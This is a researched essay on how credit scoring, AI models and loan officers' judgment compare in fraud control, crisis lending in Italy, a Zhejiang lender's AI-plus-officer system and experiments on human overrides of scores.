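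In August 2026, an Australian regulator suspected that hundreds of millions of dollars of home loans were fraudulent (Williams, 2026, *Hundreds of millions in suspected fraudulent home loans exposed*), though we can't tell from that total how much AI contributed. The same month, the fraud chief of Experian, a credit bureau, called AI-made documents "near impossible" to detect (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect*). Experian has an interest in the warning because it sells fraud-prevention services. Writing about American crimes from earlier in the decade, Lee (2026, *Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake-document risk*) notes that people also forged loan documents before they had these tools.

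Better forgeries weaken the distinction between hard and soft information. If a stranger can no longer tell a real payslip from a fake by looking, the lender has to confirm the borrower's income directly with the employer or the tax office, or rely on someone who knows the borrower.

### Fraud when people decide

Loan officers who rely on their own judgment can also take bribes, lend to friends, or help borrowers invent incomes, as some did with subprime mortgages. Bribery is especially hard to measure because both sides want to hide it, and none of these studies estimates how common it was before credit scoring.

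Favoritism also survived at lenders that advertised their technology, because software limits favoritism only if nobody can bypass it. The subcommittee reports that Blueacorn's owners told reviewers to prioritize certain large "VIPPP" loans without following the usual procedures. A consulting firm that managed many of the reviews hired at least 30 of its owner's friends and relatives, according to a former employee.

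Making people answer for their decisions can also help. In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (2015), Qian, Strahan and Yang studied reforms in 2002 and 2003 that gave individual loan officers at many Chinese banks more authority. Afterward, the internal risk ratings at the bank they examined predicted loan outcomes better. Ratings that officers had filled in carelessly or dishonestly would have predicted little, though predictive accuracy isn't a direct measure of fraud.

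No study here compares total fraud under officers and under automated checks with the same borrowers and incentives, so it is unclear whether automation increases fraud. There is better evidence that automation changes how far one successful method can spread. But a method can also spread without anybody passing it on. At the European bank, thousands of officers had the same cut-off, the same kind of bonus and the same editable boxes, so many of them could have found the same trick on their own.

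### Finding and fixing a shared weakness

A shared check can fail in every branch at once, but it may also be easier to repair. Suppose 100 branches each design their own check, and each check has a 5 percent chance of a serious weakness that costs the branch $100,000 a month. On average, five branches lose a total of $500,000 a month. If all 100 branches share one check with the same 5 percent chance of a weakness, the average loss is still $500,000 a month, but there is a 5 percent chance that they lose $10 million a month in total.

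Now suppose a single branch takes a year to notice the problem because it sees few cases, while headquarters notices within a month because it sees them all. The average total loss is then $6 million with separate checks and $500,000 with the shared one. In the bad case, however, the loss with the shared check is still $10 million, or $120 million if headquarters also takes a year. The argument for a shared check thus depends heavily on how quickly someone finds the weakness and acts.

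The European bank could have found its problem quickly because its archive held every attempt, with times and amounts. A short program could have listed the applications in which debts fell sharply within minutes of a rejection, but the archive didn't help while nobody looked at it. A bank that relies on officers' impressions has no such record. Berg and colleagues recommend that banks either change the incentives or put strong procedures in place to detect false entries. Moving the cut-off did neither, and the manipulation shifted to the new cut-off.

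Central records also made the pandemic fraud visible. Three academics used public data to flag more than a million loans, which would have been very hard with paper files in thousands of branches. Their first draft appeared only in August 2021, after the program had stopped making loans. The SBA's inspector general had warned officials earlier, but the rate of flagged loans kept rising. Griffin testified that by July 2022 the government was forgiving over 90 percent of the suspicious loans, and prosecutors had brought cases over fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

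Some changes to the checks reduced fraud. The online lender Bluevine had a lot of fraud early in the program. Its partner Celtic Bank, which federal regulators supervised, kept checking Bluevine's controls and pressed it to add new software and manual reviews. The subcommittee reports that fraud incidents then fell steeply. Griffin and colleagues cite a finding by Aman-Rana and coauthors that requiring more documents for 2021 loans above $150,000 reduced fraud without much extra burden. This requirement may be less effective now that AI can produce the documents.

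When one lender fixes its checks, fraudsters can move to another. The Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud* therefore encourages financial institutions to share examples of fraud, which makes it harder for a fraud ring to reuse a method. Sharing also helps lenders detect fraud that none of them could see alone, such as ten loans to the same address, each from a different lender.

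Shared credit records sometimes help victims discover and report fraud. In India, police arrested two brothers who had allegedly used AI editing apps to alter other people's identity documents and take more than 70 loans, totalling over 10 million rupees, from online lenders that did not check identities in person. Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools* says the case was discovered when a man in Delhi found loans he had never taken out on his credit record. If criminals invent a borrower instead of impersonating a real person, there may be nobody to notice the loans, so lenders have to find the fraud themselves.

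## How scoring banks behaved in two Italian crises

A recession makes nearly every firm look worse on paper, including firms that would recover if their banks kept lending. A loan officer who knows the owner may be able to tell whether a firm's losses are temporary. A score built from accounts and payment records may not show this, so banks that rely on scores could turn away more sound firms in a crisis. They could also avoid losses that a local manager would have incurred by lending out of loyalty.

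Italy has good data for studying both effects. The Bank of Italy, the country's central bank, surveys banks on how they make loan decisions, including how much they rely on scores and how much power they give branch managers. It also keeps a credit register, which records how much each firm has borrowed from each bank, except for debts below about €30,000. Researchers have combined these sources to study the downturn after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

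### Comparing lenders to the same firm

If a bank lends less in a recession, it may have become stricter, or its customers may have wanted less credit. Economists can separate the two explanations by comparing banks that lend to the same firm, a method that Khwaja and Mian pioneered in 2008. It suits Italy because many Italian firms borrow from several banks at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each borrow from bank A, which relies on scores, and bank B, which doesn't. The first firm is expanding, and A raises its credit by 2 percent while B raises it by 6 percent. The second firm is in trouble, and A cuts its credit by 14 percent while B cuts it by 10 percent. The firms' needs are very different, but A's lending grows 4 points less than B's in both cases. In general, researchers fit the equation

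change in credit = F + γ · S + error

to every pair of a bank and a firm. F takes a separate value for each firm, which absorbs anything that affects all of the firm's lenders alike, such as its need for credit or its risk of failing. S is 1 for banks that use scoring and 0 for others, so γ is the average difference between the two kinds of bank when they deal with the same customer. In the example, γ is −4.

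Banerjee, Gambacorta and Sette (2017), in *The real effects of relationship lending*, also give each bank its own value in each year, which removes any change that affects all of a bank's customers, such as a shortage of funds. The remaining differences show whether the bank treated some customers, such as long-standing ones, better than others, but no longer show whether it lent more or less overall.

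The method assumes that a firm in need of money doesn't favor any one of its banks, though many firms probably ask the bank they know best first. It also excludes every firm that has only one lender. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) lost 37 percent of their observations this way in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, and these may be the firms for which a banker's personal knowledge matters most. When the comparison is between scoring banks and others, γ also captures the effects of any other differences between them that the researcher hasn't adjusted for.

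### Lending after Lehman Brothers failed

Banks that made substantial use of scoring slowed their lending to firms in the 2008-09 downturn, according to *Lending organization and credit supply during the 2008-09 crisis* (Del Prete, Pagnini and colleagues, 2017). Banks that gave their branch managers more power tended to expand credit faster.

Pagnini, Del Prete and colleagues' earlier version of the study, *Lending Organization and Credit Supply During the Crisis*, reports that adopting scoring did not by itself affect credit growth. Credit grew more slowly only at banks that treated the score as crucial in judging a customer. Two banks with similar models could therefore behave quite differently in the crisis, which resembles Berger and Frame's distinction between American "rules" and "discretion" banks.

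These studies used information on firms' demand for credit, but they compared whole banks instead of different lenders to the same firm. Marchetti and Pozzolo, in *Bank organization and credit supply at difficult times*, argue that such data can't adequately separate supply from demand. For example, if the banks that used scoring most had many customers in export industries, their lending might have slowed because those customers had fewer orders to finance.

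Marchetti and Pozzolo applied the same-firm method to about 24,000 pairs of banks and firms, covering more than 3,000 firms and about 500 banks. They measured how credit lines, which let a firm borrow as needed up to a limit, changed between September 2008 and March 2009. Banks that used scoring did not cut credit detectably more than banks that didn't.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Marchetti and Pozzolo knew only whether a bank used scoring, and more than half of the banks did. Pagnini and colleagues also found no effect when they used that measure. The estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error is about three and a half times the average cut in credit lines, so scoring could have had a large effect in either direction.

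The number of levels in a bank's hierarchy had a clearer effect. Banks with more levels cut credit more, especially to smaller firms. Stein's theory predicts this, because a branch manager's belief that a small firm will recover is harder to pass up a longer chain. Marchetti and Pozzolo found no such pattern for firms' riskiness or profitability, which any bank can read from the accounts. This suggests the banks differed mainly in how well they used information that wasn't in the accounts.

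Their evidence on how scoring banks treated small firms is mixed. Compared with other banks, scoring banks cut credit more for firms in the second-smallest quarter by size than for the largest firms. The estimate for the smallest quarter is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

A shortage of capital probably also explains some of the slowdown, because banks with little capital cut credit more than others did. On average, only the largest quarter of banks reduced their credit lines, while smaller banks increased theirs. Larger banks were more likely to use scoring. In a simple comparison, scoring would therefore appear to cause cuts that these banks would have had to make even if loan officers had decided on every loan. Marchetti and Pozzolo adjust for size and capital, which is another reason to take their weaker result for scoring seriously.

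Local discretion did not always mean more credit. Del Prete and colleagues found that lending grew more slowly where branch managers had been in the same branch for a long time, even though these managers might be expected to know local firms best and to use that knowledge to keep lending. Earlier evidence had shown the opposite.

Pagnini and colleagues suggest that headquarters moved managers more often because it worried they would side with local firms against the bank. A manager who expected a successor to examine the loans soon would have had good reason to be careful. Hertzberg and coauthors found that loan officers reported more bad news when they were about to hand over their borrowers, which makes this explanation more believable.

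Del Prete, Pagnini and colleagues (2013), in *Getting organized to lend in a period of crisis*, compared surveys of Italian banks from 2006 and 2009. Scoring spread, even among smaller banks, but larger banks began using ratings more to set interest rates and less to decide whether to lend. After the crisis began, banks gave more weight to both hard and soft information and asked for more guarantees. The trend toward giving branches more power seems to have stopped, and branch managers' average tenure fell.

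### Long relationships as insurance

A bank that knows its borrowers well can keep lending to some firms that a score would reject. *Relationship and Transaction Lending in a Crisis* (Bolton, Freixas and colleagues, 2013) presents a theoretical model of this. In the model, relationship banks gather information on their borrowers, which lets them lend to profitable firms during a crisis, but they have higher operating costs than "transaction" banks, which lend at arm's length.

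Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 firms have equally bad accounts after a year of recession. Sixty are basically sound and have a 5 percent chance of default, while the other 40 are failing and have a 50 percent chance. A bank earns €4,000 on each loan a firm repays and loses €40,000 on each default.

A bank that sees only the accounts expects 23 of the 100 firms to default. It would lose an average of €6,120 per loan, so it refuses them all. A bank that can identify the 60 sound firms earns an average of €1,800 on each, or €108,000 in total. In a boom, when perhaps only 5 of the 100 firms are failing, both banks can lend profitably to everyone, so knowing which firms are sound is worth much less. However, a bank has to start gathering that knowledge before a recession begins.

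The Italian evidence fits this account fairly well. Gambacorta and colleagues' summary of research on the 2008 crisis reports that a firm got more credit from banks that were closer to it, had dealt with it for longer, or supplied a larger share of its borrowing than from its other lenders. Banerjee and colleagues found that firms with longer banking relationships got cheaper credit after Lehman failed and kept up investment and employment better than other firms.

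Firms seem to have paid for this protection in advance. Among firms with long banking relationships, the protection was greater for those that had paid higher interest rates before the crisis. The extra interest was a little like an insurance premium, although no contract obliged the bank to pay out.

Banks also needed enough capital to protect their long-standing customers. The European debt crisis a few years later threatened the survival of some Italian banks, and only well-capitalized banks then protected these customers. A weak bank may lack the capital to lend to a firm even when it knows the firm is sound.

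Evergreening does not seem to explain why long relationships with a bank helped firms. In evergreening, a bank lends more to a failing firm so that the firm can keep paying its old loans, which hides the loss for a while. Banerjee and colleagues found that banks increased lending more to firms with overdue loans, which is consistent with evergreening, but this had little to do with how long the relationship had lasted. Long relationships also protected firms about equally whether their debt or profits were high or low.

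These studies use the length of a relationship as a proxy for what the bank knows about the firm. But a long relationship can also involve an unwritten promise of help in hard times, which a bank could keep without special knowledge of the firm. A bank that replaced its officers' judgment with a scoring model would lose their knowledge, but it could still favor old customers, for example by giving them extra points.

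### Caution or error

In the example, the bank that saw only the accounts was right, given what it knew, to refuse all 100 firms, even though 77 of them would have repaid. Slower lending by the banks that relied heavily on scores could likewise have been sensible for each bank and still have caused many false rejections.

*Credit Scoring and the Quality of Business Credit During the Crisis* (Demma, 2017) offers some evidence from later defaults that banks that relied more heavily on scoring had better loans to firms between 2008 and 2011. The comparison covers banks that had adopted scoring before the crisis and used it to evaluate loans. Slow loan growth alone is unlikely to explain the result. New loans take time to go bad, so a bank that stops making them would usually see its share of bad loans rise.

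The improvement was statistically significant only for loans to large firms. Demma suggests that scoring added little for small firms because banks traditionally judge them mainly on soft information.

Albareto, Felici and Sette (2016), in *Does credit scoring improve the selection of borrowers and credit quality?*, reached a different conclusion about small borrowers. They found that scoring did not change banks' general willingness to lend to small businesses, but it reduced defaults, particularly among the smaller borrowers. Defaults also fell more at banks that used scores mainly to monitor existing borrowers.

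They used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate differences in scoring that don't come from the banks' own circumstances, so their result may be less affected by which banks choose to use scores. But Demma looked specifically at the crisis years, when scoring may have been more or less useful than usual. So it is still unclear whether scoring helped banks judge small firms in the crisis.

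Better loan quality also doesn't prove that a bank's caution reduced lenders' total losses. Suppose a firm owes €100,000 to each of two banks. The first calls in its loan, and the second lends the firm the money to repay it. If the firm then fails with nothing left, the first bank loses nothing and the second loses €200,000. The cautious bank has a better record, but the total loss is the same as if both had kept their loans in place. A sound firm may even fail if no other lender replaces the withdrawn credit. None of these studies measures how often either happened.

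Banks' treatment of firms near the boundary between two risk categories provides better evidence of error. Rodano, Serrano-Velarde and Tarantino (2015), in *Lending Standards Over the Credit Cycle*, used a feature of the Italian credit market that puts comparable firms into different categories, much as a credit score of 619 or 620 separated similar American mortgage applicants. In the boom, banks narrowed the gap between the interest rates they charged "substandard" and "performing" firms. In the downturn, they tightened lending abruptly, and firms that narrowly fell into the substandard category lost access to credit.

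If the firms on either side of the line were so similar, risk can't justify treating them so differently. Some of the refusals on the wrong side must then have been no more justified than if the same bank had refused firms on the other side. But a bank with less money to lend had to refuse some firms, so removing the line might have changed which firms lost credit more than how many did.

Pierri and Timmer, cited by Gambacorta and colleagues, studied technology more broadly. They found that banks that had adopted more information technology before the global financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and lent more. If technology had only made banks more cautious, they would have lent less.

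This finding concerns technology in general, though, and a bank with many computers may still rely on its staff's judgment. *Information Technology and Banking Organization* (2017) found that, among nearly 300 Italian banks, those with more information and communication technology gave their branch managers more power over small-business loans, especially if the banks relied more on soft information. Technology may have helped some banks by giving good loan officers better tools, or by letting headquarters check their work afterward instead of approving every loan.

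### AI scoring and the pandemic

Gambacorta and colleagues studied banks that used AI, meaning machine learning on large datasets, to help judge borrowers. Only 9 of the 124 banks in the sample did so at the start of 2019, and 14 of 117 at the end of 2020. These banks tended to be large, and at the end of 2019 they held about 38 percent of the lending the study covered.

The study counts a bank as an AI bank from the year the bank reported first adopting the technology for this purpose, and assumes that it used AI for all its loans from then on. If some banks were only running small projects, the measured differences between AI banks and others would be smaller than the true effect of AI scoring.

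The study compares how banks treated old and new customers in 2019 and 2020. The table shows the effect of doubling the length of a customer's relationship with a bank, calculated from the study's coefficients. Term loans run for a fixed period, unlike credit lines.

| Effect of a relationship twice as long | Banks without AI scoring | Banks with AI scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly growth of term loans, 2019 | −0.31 points | +0.52 points |
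| Quarterly growth of term loans, 2020 | +0.63 points | +0.45 points |
| Interest rate on term loans, 2019 | +0.11 points | +0.06 points |
| Interest rate on term loans, 2020 | +0.05 points | +0.03 points |

Banks without AI scoring behaved as the insurance theory predicts. In 2019 their long-standing customers got less new credit than newer customers and paid higher interest on it. In 2020 they got more new credit than newer customers and still paid extra interest, but less than half as much as in 2019.

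Banks that used AI scoring treated long-standing customers about the same in both years. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that AI scoring reduces both the extra cost of relationship lending in normal times and the extra help it provides in a crisis.

During the pandemic, old customers' loans grew faster than newer customers' loans at both AI banks and other banks. The difference was slightly smaller at AI banks, but that could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that their old customers were worse off. AI banks gave old customers less extra help in 2020 mainly because they had already been treating them better than other banks did in 2019. On these figures, old customers of AI banks gave up less before the crisis and got about the same support during it.

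That may be too generous to AI scoring, because the 2020 estimates are imprecise. The margin of error on the gap in loan growth runs from about 0.7 points worse at AI banks to 0.3 points better. At the unfavorable end, AI banks' old customers would have had no advantage over newer ones.

The study also looked at firms' total borrowing. For a firm that got half its credit from its main lender, the study's coefficients imply that term loans grew about 2.4 percent more in 2020 if that lender was a long-standing one rather than a newer one. This advantage was about 1.7 percent if the main lender used AI scoring. The effects on investment and employment were also somewhat weaker with a lender that used AI scoring, but the evidence for this is less certain.

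These results don't show whether AI banks lent more or less overall, because the main comparison removes anything that affects all of a bank's customers. Without that adjustment, Gambacorta and colleagues found no significant change in AI banks' term lending during the pandemic, but the margin of error was very wide.

*The role of banks’ technology adoption in credit markets during the pandemic* (Branzoli, Rainone and Supino, 2023) addresses total lending more directly. It compares banks that lent to the same firm, using data on 463 banks and about 366,000 firms, and measures technology adoption by the share of operating costs each bank spent on technology. Banks that spent a larger share increased their lending more after the pandemic began. The extra credit went mainly to smaller and financially sounder firms.

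Some of this reflected the ability to lend online more than better judgment. The effect was strongest in the second quarter of 2020, when restrictions on movement were tightest. Firms' credit also grew more if they had borrowed from banks that could make loans entirely online. A bank whose customers can apply from home will lend more in a lockdown even if its model is no better than other banks' models.

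But Branzoli and colleagues also found that credit grew more at firms whose banks used new technologies, including AI, to assess risk. A branch near the borrower helped only if the bank also offered online services.

State guarantees make 2020 a poor test of how well any bank judged risk. Firms urgently needed cash, and guarantees were widely available for term loans, which made up most of the new lending. As in the American Paycheck Protection Program, the guarantees gave lenders less reason to judge risk carefully. Gambacorta and colleagues adjust for how much of each firm's credit was guaranteed, but this can't show what the banks would have done if they had faced the full risk.

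Credit lines are a better guide because guarantees played a smaller part in them. In 2019, long-standing customers' credit lines grew more slowly than newer customers'. In 2020, this gap largely disappeared at banks without AI scoring. It seems to have narrowed less at banks that used it, but the difference between the two groups of banks is well within the margin of error. Firms also used credit lines much less during the pandemic, so there is less to measure.

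The small number of AI banks is a further problem. The study has about 4 million quarterly observations, but AI scoring varies only between banks, and five of the 14 adopted it during the two years. If two or three of the largest had an unusual policy toward old customers for reasons unrelated to AI, the results could reflect that policy.

Automated lending does not always shrink in a crisis. In Khoei's study of American car lenders, those with automated systems kept lending much as before when the pandemic began, while lenders' staff made loans smaller and shorter. In Italy after 2008, the banks that relied most on scores were the ones that slowed their lending. One reason for the difference may be that some borrowers' records change faster than others. A firm's falling sales soon appear in its accounts and payments, which can lead a model to reject firms that would recover. A car buyer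 who has just lost a job can keep a good credit score until the first missed bill, so a model can approve someone who is already in trouble.

AI scoring may make lending follow such records more closely. In a simple comparison, Gambacorta and colleagues found that AI banks' lending responded more to changes in a firm's operating profit than other banks' lending did. This is useful when a fall in profit means the firm is failing, but less so in a lockdown, when a restaurant's profit can vanish for three months and then return.

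## A Chinese lender that brought loan officers back

A small-business lender in Zhejiang province, in eastern China, has made lending decisions in three ways. Loan officers made them from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model decided on every application by itself. Since then, the model has made a recommendation and a loan officer has made the final decision.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the company brought loan officers back. Chinese regulators capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so it could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Competition had also increased, and the company wanted to reach a wider range of small firms, for which soft information probably matters more.

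An example with invented numbers shows how the cap raises the value of soft information. Suppose a lender pays 5 percent a year for its money, and recovers half the principal and no interest when a borrower defaults. To break even on a one-year loan to a borrower with a 30 percent chance of default, it must charge 28.6 percent interest, which is more than the cap allows. But suppose half of the borrowers who appear to have this risk actually have a 10 percent chance of default, and the other half have a 50 percent chance. A loan officer who can tell them apart can lend profitably to the safer half at rates above about 11 percent.

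The company hired experienced officers from other lenders instead of rehiring its former ones. Chen and colleagues studied only loans from 2024, so they can compare the officers' decisions with the model's recommendations, but not with the company's results under full automation.

### How officers changed the AI's recommendations

The model uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit records and data on the applicant's spending. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests a credit limit, interest rate and term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer. The officer and the employee who handled the application meet the applicant online for about half an hour, and the officer writes down the reasons for the decision.

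The study covers 18,490 approved loans and 24 officers. On average, the officers raised the credit limit from about 127,000 yuan to 162,000, cut the interest rate from 18.2 percent to 14.5, and lengthened the term from 17 months to 25.

The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of these loans. The company told the researchers that officers rarely rejected an application the AI had approved. The officers could therefore correct many of the AI's false rejections but left most of its false approvals in place.

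Very few of the borrowers failed to repay their principal. The AI had recommended refusing most of them, so many of those refusals would probably have been false rejections. However, officers followed some of the AI's other recommendations to refuse, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The company collects debts aggressively. It may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates and then sue, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. Some borrowers may have repaid only because of this pressure.

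### What the profit figures assume

Chen and colleagues calculated the profit on each loan and compared it with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9 percent more than the 12,109 yuan estimated for the AI. In slides from May 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that the officers' gain averaged 0.21 percent of the amount lent, with a median of 0.18 percent. Officers did better than the AI on 57 percent of loans.

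These averages are sensitive to several assumptions, including the interest rate used for loans the AI would have refused. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent that money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, which lowers the AI's average rate from 18.2 percent to 16.4 percent. Using the rates the AI suggested for those loans would raise its estimated profit and shrink the officers' gain.

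The result also depends on how much people would have borrowed under the AI's limits. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowing rises in proportion to the limit. In one of their examples, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent, and the borrower took 100,000. Under their assumption, this borrower would have taken only 50,000 with the AI's limit.

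| | Amount borrowed | Profit | Officer's gain, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's decision | 100,000 yuan | 5,933 yuan | |
| AI, if borrowing is proportional to the limit | 50,000 yuan | 3,491 yuan | 2.4% |
| AI, if the borrower takes the same amount | 100,000 yuan | 6,982 yuan | −1.0% |

The last row is a calculation from the study's figures. The AI's limit would have covered the full amount borrowed, at a higher interest rate, so on this assumption the officer lost the company money.

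Chen and colleagues support their assumption by showing that people with higher limits borrowed more, almost in proportion. But officers may have given higher limits to people who already planned to borrow more. The true effect of a limit probably lies between the two assumptions, and the average gain of 0.21 percent is small enough that a modest change could turn it into a loss.

In discussion slides that share the study's title, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu objects most strongly to a third assumption, that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under the AI's terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't repay the larger debt, the calculation counts the AI's smaller loan as a default too. Refusing a bad borrower doesn't improve the AI's results either, because the calculation gives the replacement loan the same repayment record. Chen and colleagues got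 similar results after leaving out borrowers who paid more than ten days late, but this also removed the cases in which an officer's generosity did the most harm.

The calculation also assumes that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher interest rates. This favors the AI, because in a competitive market some would have gone to another lender. Because the calculation has errors in both directions, the study doesn't establish whether the officers raised or lowered profits on average.

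### When officers helped and when they hurt

The study gives better evidence on which decisions went well. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written notes to identify the soft information behind each loan. They had research assistants sort 2,000 notes by topic, then trained a language model on those to sort the rest.

The table shows how much better or worse the officer did relative to the AI when a loan had a given feature, in percentage points of the amount lent. Each figure compares loans handled by the same officer and adjusts for the month and the borrower's industry.

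| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long note | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Note discusses the firm's prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Note mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Note explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
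| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application handled in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had used | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approved at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
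| Approved around a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

Officers did better when they had learned something that probably wasn't in the AI's data. According to one note, a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished. A model's data could show the rise in debt but might not include the reason.

Personal ties had the opposite effect. When an officer came from the borrower's home province, the officer's decisions cost the company about 1,000 yuan per 100,000 lent, compared with the officer's other decisions. Favoritism seems a likelier explanation than any extra knowledge the officer might have had about the borrower.

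Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues also did worse. The company encouraged this rivalry by showing everyone's progress in real time on a large screen in the meeting room.

The largest loss was on borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues attribute it to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a model's advice even when following it would give better results. They quote an officer who claimed to have better judgment than the model after more than ten years of experience. But the study doesn't measure distrust directly. These applications may just be hard for people to assess, as complex car loans were for the American lender's staff.

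The evidence on requests for documents is weaker still. Officers made fewer requests when they had soft information to write about. When Chen and colleagues included all the features together, the estimated loss fell to 0.20 points, an estimate that could be due to chance.

Peak hours and holidays are proxies for fatigue and distraction. The holiday result resembles what Campbell and colleagues found at an American credit union, where soft information did more harm just before a weekend.

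When Chen and colleagues tested these features one at a time, even the most informative model explained only about 2 percent of the variation in results. Knowing that an officer was tired or had a useful note therefore doesn't help the company much in judging whether to trust a particular decision.

Another problem Liu raises is that the study covers only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping records of people it refused. For example, an officer may have refused a loan after learning that the borrower's family would not help, and that case would be missing from the data. The remaining notes mostly contain good news, which probably makes soft information look more useful than it was. The losses from favoritism and targets may be larger than they appear, because the missing refusals probably came from stricter officers.

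### Making officers answer for loan quality

On July 1, 2024, the company began to evaluate officers on the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months as well as on the number they approved, giving each equal weight. Until then, loan quality had not explicitly counted.

Much of the loss on borrowers from the officer's own province disappeared, as did much of the loss in remote areas. Notes about family support became more valuable, and notes about a firm's prospects probably did too. One would expect both changes if officers had begun to look harder for reasons to doubt a borrower.

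But officers who were behind their colleagues did even worse than before, perhaps because the number of approvals still made up half of their evaluation. Losses at peak hours and on borrowers with several loans also grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended on quality, and that decisions became more tiring. An officer who tries to examine every file closely may suffer more when there are too many.

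The company had no comparison group of officers who stayed under the old rules. At about the same time, it also separated the department that approved loans from the one that found borrowers, whose main target was volume. Either change could have reduced favoritism.

### A slider for adjusting the score

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who can use judgment. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that sold goods on credit to close to 500,000 customers. The suppliers bought credit scores and credit limit recommendations from Credit2B, whose model predicted whether each customer would pay late.

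Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation, though they could still depart from it when granting credit. After the change, the gap between actual credit and the recommended limit grew 18 percent more among suppliers with the slider. They increased some customers' credit and cut others', without lending more overall.

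Customers of the suppliers with the slider paid more promptly, and their later credit scores improved more. All of the improvement came from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other firms, human adjustments had no detectable effect, presumably because the model could get enough information about firms with an online presence from public data.

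Where suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider did worse on credit risk but saw a larger rise in future orders. A supplier may accept a worse payer to sell more goods. The model was designed only to predict late payment, so an override that looks like a mistake by that measure can be a sensible business decision.

The experiment was short, and one of its two measures was a later score from the same model, which might not capture every risk. Costello also serves on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, because it used random assignment, the experiment provides better evidence than the Zhejiang study does that human judgment can improve on a model's recommendations, at least for borrowers on whom the model has little information.

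### Committees that expected a score

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested whether a score makes people work harder, apart from any information it gives them. They studied BancaMia, a Colombian bank that made small loans to firms without audited accounts. Its officers collected information in person, for example by counting the tables a restaurant served at lunch. A committee of the officer, the branch manager, and one or two specialists then decided on the loan.

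The committees approved almost every application they decided on, and mainly adjusted the loan amount. They failed to decide on 11 percent of applications, and either referred these to a regional manager or returned them for more information. Both steps were expensive for the bank. A regional manager's basic pay was at least four times a loan officer's.

The trial ran for four months at eight branches. J-PAL's *The Impact of Credit Scores on Lending in Colombia* reports a sample of 1,422 people. When a committee took up an application, a research assistant in the room used random numbers to assign the application to one of three groups. In one group, the committee never saw a score. In another, it saw the score at the start. In the third, it made a provisional decision first, knowing that it would then see the score.

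Using scores cut the share of undecided applications by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42 percent. In the group that made provisional decisions, three-quarters of the improvement came before committees saw the score, and they almost never changed those decisions afterward. The score also used only information already available to the committees, so they could learn little from it.

Paravisini and Schoar can't say exactly why expecting a score helped. Members may have been less willing to exaggerate a friend's creditworthiness when the score would soon show otherwise. They may also have felt safer making a difficult decision if they could later point to a score that supported it.

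Default rates did not detectably differ among the three groups, so the extra decisions don't seem to have been careless. The branches in the trial had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches without scores, but this comparison is weaker evidence because it was not randomized.

In Zhejiang, by contrast, officers see the recommendation before they meet the borrower. They may look for facts that fit it or, if they distrust the model, for reasons to reject it. If officers made a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, the company would have a record of what each one thought independently. It could also see how often officers changed their minds and whether those changes improved the results.

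### Showing reviewers the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan reviewers received recommendations from an accurate algorithm. Only some reviewers could see the main factors behind each recommendation.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that seeing these factors made reviewers better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though they did not disagree much more often. They improved particularly when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent. In a hypothetical case, the algorithm lists a stable income in an applicant's favor but also recommends refusal because the income is uncertain.

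Reviewers and the algorithm together turned away fewer qualified borrowers, without approving significantly more who later defaulted. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which reviewers corrected the algorithm. Decisions got worse when reviewers disagreed with it too often.

A model's explanations may not help a reviewer much if the reviewer has nothing to compare them with. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company. Reviewers made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information about the borrower and an explanation from the model. The combination also reduced gender bias.

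### Overrides at German savings banks

Loan officers who override a score can also correct its mistakes outside an experiment. At the German savings banks that Puri and coauthors studied, officers seem to have picked out borrowers who were safer than their scores suggested.

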